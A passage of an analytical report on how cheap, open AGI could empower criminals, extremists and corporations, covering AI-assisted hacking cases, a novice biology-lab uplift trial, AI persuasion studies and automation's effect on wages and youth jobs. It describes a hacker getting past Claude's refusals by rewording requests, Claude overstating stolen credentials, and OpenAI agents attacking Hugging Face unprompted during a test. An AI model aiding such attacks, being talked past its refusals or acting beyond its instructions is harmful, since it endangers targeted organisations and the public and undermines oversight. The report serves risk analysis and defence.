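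The second case was espionage by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes the Chinese government sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that the group was using Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, built the system that ran Claude, and approved a few important decisions in each operation, such as whether to start stealing data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding security flaws, writing exploits and sorting through stolen information.

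The group broke into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to verify its account. GTG-1002 also had a state's backing, so the case mainly shows how much labour AI can save a state. A gang with the same model and a similar system might save as much, but it would lack a state's intelligence on targets and protection from arrest.

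### Real attacks in 2026

The attack most relevant to small groups took place in January and February 2026. Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers had limited skills, but AI helped them plan the attacks and write the software to carry them out, on a scale that would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. They stole passwords from several organizations and targeted their backups, which often comes before attempted extortion.

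They found no new flaws, however, and got in through devices that owners had left exposed to the internet with weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. When they met better defences, they usually gave up and looked for an easier target.

In another case, the Israeli security company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies around the turn of the year. According to Gambit, Claude looked for flaws and wrote programs to exploit them, while the hacker kept rewording requests that Claude had at first refused. Some of the agencies Gambit named denied that anyone had broken in.

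In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so the case is not evidence of what criminals can do today, but it shows that many capable agents can attack a real organization together. A gang with an equally good open model could try this on purpose.

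*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports AI-assisted attacks late in the year on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered attack. Neither report explains what the AI did, who was behind the attacks, or whether they would have failed without AI.

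The Claude cases became known partly because Anthropic could look at its users' conversations, and Amazon found its case after the attackers left their files on an unprotected server. A careful criminal running GLM-5.3 on rented chips would leave no conversations for an AI company to look at. The shortage of well-documented attacks with open models is therefore only weak evidence that few have happened.

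### Who gains more, skilled criminals or novices?

Skilled criminals may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they know what to ask for and can tell when a model is wrong. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 somewhat support this. Kumari reports that Anthropic used a smaller version of the model to turn two known browser flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. But the people involved were security researchers, and a novice might not have known what to do in that time.

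If only skilled criminals benefited from AGI, there would be more attacks but few new kinds of attacker. Whether they gain more than novices depends partly on how one measures the gain. Suppose a model raises experts' chance of success from 50% to 75% and novices' from 2% to 20%. Experts gain 25 percentage points and novices only 18, but novices now succeed ten times as often as before. If novices make 50 attempts for every one by an expert, they add 36 successful attacks for each one that experts add.

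Real cases suggest that AI does help novices. Besides the extortion case, Anthropic's August 2025 report described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't have written the harder parts without Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a year of attacks in which people misused AI. They question the traditional assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more technically sophisticated or use more techniques. If AI can supply the techniques, a complicated attack no longer proves that an experienced team was behind it.

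Novices may not have to run a model themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the blogger joshuasaxe181906 expects a black market in access to open models and in the software that directs them, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. A few skilled people could then equip many unskilled ones, much as the ransomware seller did. Buyers would still have to choose victims, collect ransoms and avoid the police.

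Most attacks don't need advanced AI. The criminals Amazon described exploited weak passwords, and GTG-1002 relied heavily on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Familiar precautions would therefore stop many AI-assisted attacks too. According to Engadget, Haigh said that only the urgency of the NCSC's advice was new. However, organizations with weak passwords and unpatched software have often survived because nobody got round to attacking them. Being small and unimportant gives less protection when an attack needs little human work, even if criminals never learn to do anything that only states could do before.

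### Evidence of a real change

More attacks by known criminal groups would show that AI saves labour, but to show that it enables new attackers, investigators would need to find groups with no earlier record doing things that used to take an expert team. If criminals used a larger share of previously unknown flaws, and states and spyware companies a smaller share, that would suggest the skill of finding them was spreading. Criminals can also buy exploits, though, so investigators would need seized computers or chat records showing that a model had found the flaw.

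An uplift trial with both novices and experts could show more directly who gains from an open model. Participants would need to attack a network with a security team that could respond. AISI's Zero Energy test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. According to Mathur, models in the test's next version will start both outside and inside the network, which should show whether they can break in as well as move around.

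If novices with an open model could regularly break into networks defended by a competent security team, that would be strong evidence that a skill once confined to states and a few criminal gangs had become widely available. If they succeeded only on undefended networks, and police kept tracing serious attacks to people who were already good at hacking, open models would mainly let existing criminals attack more victims.

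## Political radicals: weapons, attack planning and propaganda

Violent political groups have seldom used the most advanced weapons of their time. In *Power to the People*, a history of how such groups adopted new technology, the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that they prefer tools almost anyone can get and use. If she is right, AGI should matter much more to them once it is cheap than while only governments can afford to run it.

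### What dynamite and the Kalashnikov had in common

Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, governments and scientific elites control the new technology, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons. In an open one, Cronin writes in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, private groups and hobbyists can buy the technology and find their own uses for it.

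*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews, discusses her two main examples, dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Alfred Nobel meant dynamite for industry. Armies found its blast too violent for artillery, but anarchists and nationalists soon made small bombs with it. Governments were reluctant to restrict it because mines and railways relied on it, and before long there were as many as 125 varieties.

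The AK-47 began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in 1948 and at first kept it even from its allies. It later let China, Egypt and others make it, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission. Rebels won 35% of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the spread of the Kalashnikov was one of several reasons for the increase.

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke cite Cronin's view that violent groups are attracted to technologies that are cheap, simple, on general sale, easy to carry and hide, and effective in combination with other new technologies. Most groups are still slow to adopt such technologies. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last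 decade. Groups stick with what works because a bomb that doesn't go off wastes money and may lead the police to its makers.

An open-weight AGI would have most of the features on Cronin's list. It would also be unusually easy to use, because people could ask it questions in their own language. One reviewer notes that Cronin doubted nonstate groups would get or adopt full artificial intelligence, but she was writing before anyone could download a capable chatbot.

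But Nobel couldn't know who used his dynamite, while a company that runs an AGI model on its own servers can read what people ask it. Only a downloaded model gives its user the same anonymity. AGI also isn't a weapon. It can give advice or write software for a drone, but somebody still has to get the drone and the explosives and make them work.

This second difference matters because much of what violent groups know is practical skill. The Islamic State built increasingly lethal car bombs in Iraq and Syria, but Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. An AGI could have preserved the engineers' written methods. It is harder to say whether it could have turned new recruits into competent engineers, but biologists have run an experiment on a very similar question.

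### A trial with 153 novices

Mitre calls an AGI that helps nonexperts build weapons a "malicious mentor". The best public test of this idea is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

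The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a sizeable benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

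Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. In the genetic engineering task, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

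An attacker has to get through every stage, so small gains at each one could in principle multiply. If three tasks were independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would make finishing all three almost 2.9 times as likely. But the model's estimated gain for the three core tasks together is only 1.32-fold, perhaps because the same few capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology questions that could be answered at a computer. Around nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most safety tests of new models also consist of questions on a computer, so they probably overstate how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

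### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, and then combine all the steps, so the trial makes the job look easier than it is. But the trial used models from mid-2025. Models have improved since then, people have had more practice with them, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

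The trial may also have studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on an online forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. As in hacking, experts are better at spotting a model's mistakes, and they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now run some specialized biological design software by themselves. This lets people without the skills to run the software use it, and lets experts test many more designs.

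Developers publish their own judgements, which are more recent than the trial but much harder to check. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible, and they suggest that Anthropic is more worried about capable teams than about the novices in the trial.

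In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers compared the open-weight model with 12 others, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". They used automated tests, and other AI models graded some of the answers. Such a comparison measures only marginal risk, which can be low even if all 13 models are dangerous. The rating may also not last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with malicious aims can train an open model further to make it better at harmful tasks, and can study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

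### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than almost any other private group to having the resources for mass killing. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a lot of money, and many scientists and engineers, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its chemical weapons were more effective. In 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

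Some of the cult's obstacles were gaps in knowledge. Its biologists misjudged what they had, and a good adviser might have told them so. AGI could give this sort of help, which is a reason not to take much comfort from past failures like the cult's.

The cult's scientists also had little experience of making such weapons. Despite their university training, they repeatedly failed to get good results from methods they had read about. The trial suggests that the models of 2025 would have helped only a little with this. Better models might use a camera to spot and correct mistakes as they happen. GovAI also expects that it may become possible to automate laboratory work, which would reduce the manual skill an attacker needs.

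The cult solved most of its problems with materials by using its money to buy equipment and chemicals through its own companies. A lone radical with AGI usually couldn't do this, so DNA screening and similar checks on equipment would still hinder many attackers.

The cult also had trouble with organization. Its leaders valued loyalty and obedience, which didn't encourage scientists to report failure. The cult rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, so the nerve agent was impure. AGI might give more honest advice than a frightened subordinate, but leaders who ignored their scientists could also ignore AGI.

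The Aum Shinrikyo case therefore partly supports both sides. AGI would have supplied some of what the cult lacked, but the cult already had money and equipment that most radicals don't. Very few groups have both Aum's wealth and its aims.

### Chatbots in real plots

Ordinary attacks require much less skill than attacks with biological weapons, and investigators have already found chatbot records in several cases. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a Tesla truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Several people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. The soldier had served in the special forces, so he probably had other ways to learn what he needed.

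In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors said that another man, who shared his belief that people should not be born, had supplied chemicals for the bomb. The AI may have saved him some reading, but it could not have supplied the chemicals.

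In a third case, CSIS reports that Indian investigators accuse the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. The suspect had links to al-Qaeda's regional branch. Because he allegedly used YouTube as well, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT made a difference.

Chatbot records can also help the authorities. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State suspected of planning to attack the Israeli embassy in Vienna. Broekaert and Clarke say that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT conversations about explosives and his fantasies of violence. OpenAI's systems had also flagged the attacker's conversations before the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and Broekaert and Clarke criticize the company for not acting on them properly. A better detector would not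 have been enough in that case, because the failure was in how people handled the warning.

These cases show that attackers now use chatbots as readily as other people do, but none clearly shows that an attack would have failed without AI. CSIS expects AI to make inexperienced attackers somewhat more competent, but not to produce many highly sophisticated attacks. Attackers often fail because they panic or make basic mistakes, and good advice can't prevent all of these failures.

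The bigger change may be that plotters no longer have to talk to one another. Broekaert and Clarke draw on *The Terrorist's Dilemma* by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that terrorists need to communicate to organize, but that every message gives the police another chance to catch them. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot doesn't have to contact a bomb-maker abroad. OpenAI may report such a conversation if it takes place on the company's chatbot, but there may be nothing to intercept if the chatbot runs on the plotter's own computer.

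Broekaert and Clarke found a user on a server used by Islamic State supporters who recommended local models because they don't send questions to companies "that may report you to the feds". The group's official advice is much less sophisticated. In June 2025 its Afghan branch declared in a magazine that using AI was a religious duty, then retracted the claim. In the next issue, the branch suggested using chatbots to think of ideas for a modest fashion business.

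Models that run on a laptop are considerably weaker than the best ones, but this may not matter much. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, urges companies to watch for people using models to help with ordinary shootings and bombings, as well as with catastrophic weapons. It also asks the websites that host open-weight models to do what they can. These websites can refuse to host a model made for extremists, but they can't see how people use a general-purpose model after downloading it.

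### How well AI persuades

AI can do more of the work in producing propaganda than in making weapons, because propaganda needs no chemicals or laboratory. The strongest evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the study, several AI models and several groups of people tried to change volunteers' minds about British political issues in written conversations. The volunteers rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

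AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours. Later they spent another eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying its replies, but still did worse.

Much of AI's advantage came from speed. It typically replied with almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The volunteers seemed largely unable to tell true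 claims from false ones, so a propagandist loses little persuasive power by lying.

AI was also better at getting people to act. In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with AI raised it by 21.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

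### From persuasion to recruitment

None of these experiments tried to recruit anyone to violence. Joining a violent group, which can mean losing one's family, freedom or life, is very different from giving 20 pence to a children's charity, which is easy and socially approved. The volunteers had also agreed to take part and received payment for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most people would leave a conversation with an extremist chatbot long before it had made 37 claims.

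Supporters of the Islamic State have used AI since about 2023 to make images, translate texts and produce fake news bulletins. Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence so far that this has enlarged the group's audience or brought in more recruits. CSIS also notes that most propaganda fails and that many people who see extremist material reject it.

But recruiters have often relied on long personal relationships rather than clever posts, and AI could imitate such relationships cheaply. One reviewer of *Power to the People* mentions an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. At $1.80 an hour, the price worked out earlier for one copy of Kimi K3, seven hours would cost at most $12.60, so a group could hold such conversations with 1,000 people for less than $13,000 a day. That might be worthwhile for the group even if only one person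 in 1,000 joined, whereas no human recruiter would have the time. Regular contact might also counteract the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, though they didn't test this.

Coordinated AI personas, which are AI-run fake accounts that support one another, would help extremists reach more people. Adam Hadley, founder of Tech Against Terrorism, said in 2025 that extremists might soon be able to create tens of thousands of accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a large network of mediocre personas might achieve more than one brilliant chatbot. A newcomer might also mistake a crowd of fake supporters for a real movement. This is a plausible reason to worry, but experiments that pair one AI with one volunteer can't measure this effect. Social media companies look for such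 networks, and Meta says it has nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security.

Radicals can do damage without winning anyone over. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, people online wrongly accused a missing student, and the rumour spread widely. A group that flooded the internet with fake videos after an attack could make it harder to learn what had happened, and might provoke riots or revenge against a minority, even if the videos seemed credible for only a few hours.

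If everyone has equally good AI, radicals' opponents can use it too. Researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Governments and charities could offer chatbots that talk patiently with people drifting towards violence, many of whom might prefer a chatbot to a police officer. OpenAI has begun working with the company ThroughLine to direct users who show signs of radicalization to human and chatbot support. This can reach only people who use ordinary chatbots, which committed members of violent groups have reason to avoid.

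### Who would want to use such weapons

Most terrorist groups have shown little interest in killing as many people as possible. CSIS explains that they usually want political change and have supporters they don't want to harm. A disease would spread among those supporters too. Even the Islamic State, which publicized its cruelty, claimed to act for a community. AGI might make a pandemic easier to start without giving such a group any reason to start one.

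CSIS is more worried about cults and individuals who want society to collapse, some of whom the FBI classifies as "nihilistic violent extremists". They have no supporters to protect. In the past, their main weakness was having few helpers, and recruiting more is risky.

AI could help a plotter even if it were no better than the people it replaced, because he would have to approach fewer people who might report him. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that he needs four skilled helpers and that one in 20 of the people he approaches would agree. He would have to approach about 80 people. If each had a 1% chance of telling the police, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. If AI could replace three of the four helpers, he would need to approach only about 20 people, and the chance of a report would fall to about 18%.

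The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory, acting alone, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had expertise, practice and access to materials, a combination that hardly anyone with such intentions has ever had. The fear is that widely available AGI would give everyone the expertise. If many more people were able to try, the chance that at least one would succeed could be substantial, even if each had a very low chance of success.

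We can't infer from the small number of past cases how many people would try if it were easy. Some may have wanted to but given up because they didn't know where to begin. Hong and colleagues found that AI helped novices get started and get further, even when they didn't finish. For a plotter who would otherwise have given up in the first week, that could be the most important kind of help, though he would also have more chances to make a mistake that the police would notice.

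### Evidence that would change the estimate

A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the most useful single study. It would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. A fivefold increase would be obvious even in a trial of the original size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement would go with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Presumably they expected many of those who gained the skill to lack the motive or materials to use it.

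The new trial should include people with some training in biology as well as novices, and small teams as well as individuals. Researchers could have participants plan the whole project and set up the laboratory themselves, still with a harmless virus. If novices with AI usually failed at those stages, access to knowledge would matter less than the computer-based tests suggest. If they often succeeded, preventing attacks would depend much more on controls on materials.

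For ordinary attacks, investigators could publish more about what chatbots contributed, including whether the advice was correct, whether the plotter followed it, and whether he had already found it elsewhere. With enough cases, researchers could compare how often bombs failed in plots with and without AI. They would have to account for police being more likely to learn about AI use when it leaves records on a company's servers.

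Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI can recruit people to violence, but they could test whether it helps people leave extremist movements. They could randomly offer long-term conversations with AI to people who have sought help in leaving, and check months later whether they had stayed out. If weeks of contact changed people's behaviour much more than a single conversation did, extremist chatbots that kept people talking for weeks would be a more serious danger than today's propaganda suggests. Platforms that removed extremist bots could also report how many users had kept talking to them. If nearly everyone left within a minute, the 14-minute conversations in past experiments would be a poor guide to recruitment.

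## Corporations: rapid automation and private power

In "The Wild Frontier", Pavel and colleagues list corporations that rush to automate labour among the causes of disruption, alongside criminals and hostile states. However, a corporation can disrupt society without breaking the law or intending harm. The companies that build AGI could cause a different problem, because they may have capabilities that governments lack and can decide who else gets them.

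### Why firms would automate at the same time

Suppose an insurance company pays 1,000 people $80 million a year to handle claims, and AGI could do the work for $20 million. The company could save $60 million a year by replacing them. If it keeps them out of loyalty, a competitor that automates can charge lower premiums and take its customers, and the staff may lose their jobs anyway. Cheaper AGI would let more competitors do this, and do it sooner.

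The insurer bears only part of the harm from its decision. Some former employees will be out of work for a long time, the government will pay them benefits and collect less tax, and local shops will lose customers. Policyholders gain from lower premiums, so the country may still benefit overall. But the harm grows quickly if many firms automate at the same time. A thousand claims handlers can probably find other jobs while other employers are hiring, but a million office workers may not if their potential employers are all automating too. No single firm has much reason to wait, because its delay would barely change the total harm.

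Some evidence of what workers lose comes from a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025, described in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). People recently laid off from jobs exposed to AI took about a month longer than others to find work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Goldman found no significant difference between the two groups before 2023. Workers in the survey weren't asked whether AI had caused their layoff, so Goldman inferred this from their occupation, how widely their industry used AI, and whether their employer had abolished the position.

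### How wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and that point keeps rising. Firms can use machines or people for the tasks below it, but only people for the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another.

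Automation pushes wages in two directions. It raises them because output grows as machines take over tasks, and people can concentrate on the work that machines can't do, which makes each worker more valuable. It also lowers them because people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later.

A small example shows the pattern. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the amount of capital, meaning machines of every kind, including chips and robots. With one unit of labour, productivity set to 1, and the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their equations become

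output = 1 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

These hold until *a* reaches *K* ÷ (*K* + 1). Beyond that point, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. With nine units of capital, that point comes when machines can do 90% of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
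|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages more than quadruple and then fall back to their starting level, while output never falls. Workers' share of income starts to shrink well before their wages begin to fall.

The table keeps capital fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. This helps workers as long as some tasks are left to them. If automation goes from 60% to 80% while capital stays at nine units, the wage falls from 4.0 to 3.2. If capital grows to 16 units in the meantime, the wage rises to 6.25 because human work has become scarcer relative to machines. The paper's main result comes from this race between automation and capital accumulation.

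How fast automation can go without hurting workers depends on how fast capital can grow. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, faster automation raises wage growth as long as the share shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages eventually collapse, even though some tasks are never automated. These thresholds depend on an assumed return on capital, so they illustrate the argument rather than forecast wages.

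Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, starting from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
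| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

### What the collapse depends on

The most important assumption in this model is that machines become able to do everything people can do. Wages then collapse however much people save and invest, whereas without full automation they collapse only if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing even when full automation is possible, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

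The model also assumes that firms adopt each advance immediately and that machines do the work as well as people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give capital more time to accumulate. Other assumptions affect how bad a collapse would be. The basic version holds general productivity constant, but if AI also speeds up research, wages and profits both rise. Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. If minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and lose their advantage over the return on capital after 25 years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

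The model's assumptions about ownership and employment limit how well it applies to "The Wild Frontier". A single representative household owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse, while a real worker who owns no shares would not. The model also has no unemployment, because wages fall until firms want to hire everyone. Real employers seldom cut pay so freely, so a sudden drop in demand for labour would probably show up first as unemployment.

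Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could benefit workers a lot in an AGI scenario, but the economy would give up a growing share of output. No firm can do this alone. A government could try, but its companies would then be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that had equally good AGI and kept automating.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence about AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could take on. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. Employment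 in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment for all ages rose about 6%, and about 4% in the most exposed occupations. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them for exposed jobs, not from more of them leaving or losing such jobs. The decline was also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. One explanation is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

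Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only by about 9 when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. They can't tell which figure is better, because education might be a separate cause or the route by which AI has its effect. Exposed jobs also boomed relative to other jobs during the pandemic and then fell back. But they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the decline since then is not just the end of that boom. The payroll data come from ADP, whose clients are larger than typical firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in these data but only about 2 in a national survey.

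Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to compare recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure hadn't risen significantly either.

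The two findings are compatible because a graduate who takes a shop job instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Much of the 19% gap is therefore a change in the kind of work young people do rather than a loss of work, and unemployment figures don't count those who have had to settle for worse jobs.

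### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs, perhaps because new staff are harder to train from a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate analyses of AI and remote work, much higher exposure to either was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. In analyses that included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

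In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work, as well as AI, has reduced junior hiring, because the decline began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data, and accounting for remote work lowered their estimate only from 18 points to about 15. They also found the decline in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI was still associated with less junior hiring, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use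 payroll records, which show whom a firm paid. That is a reason to give the payroll study more weight on this point, though it covers fewer firms and only one country.

Findings in Europe also conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall since 2022 in full-time employment of 20–24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. The rate at which they started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30–49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

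### Whether sudden displacement has begun

Nobody has found mass displacement of workers by AI so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American corporate layoffs due to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (People Matters, *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*), while the US government counted 7.4 million displaced workers between 2023 and 2025 alone. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff.

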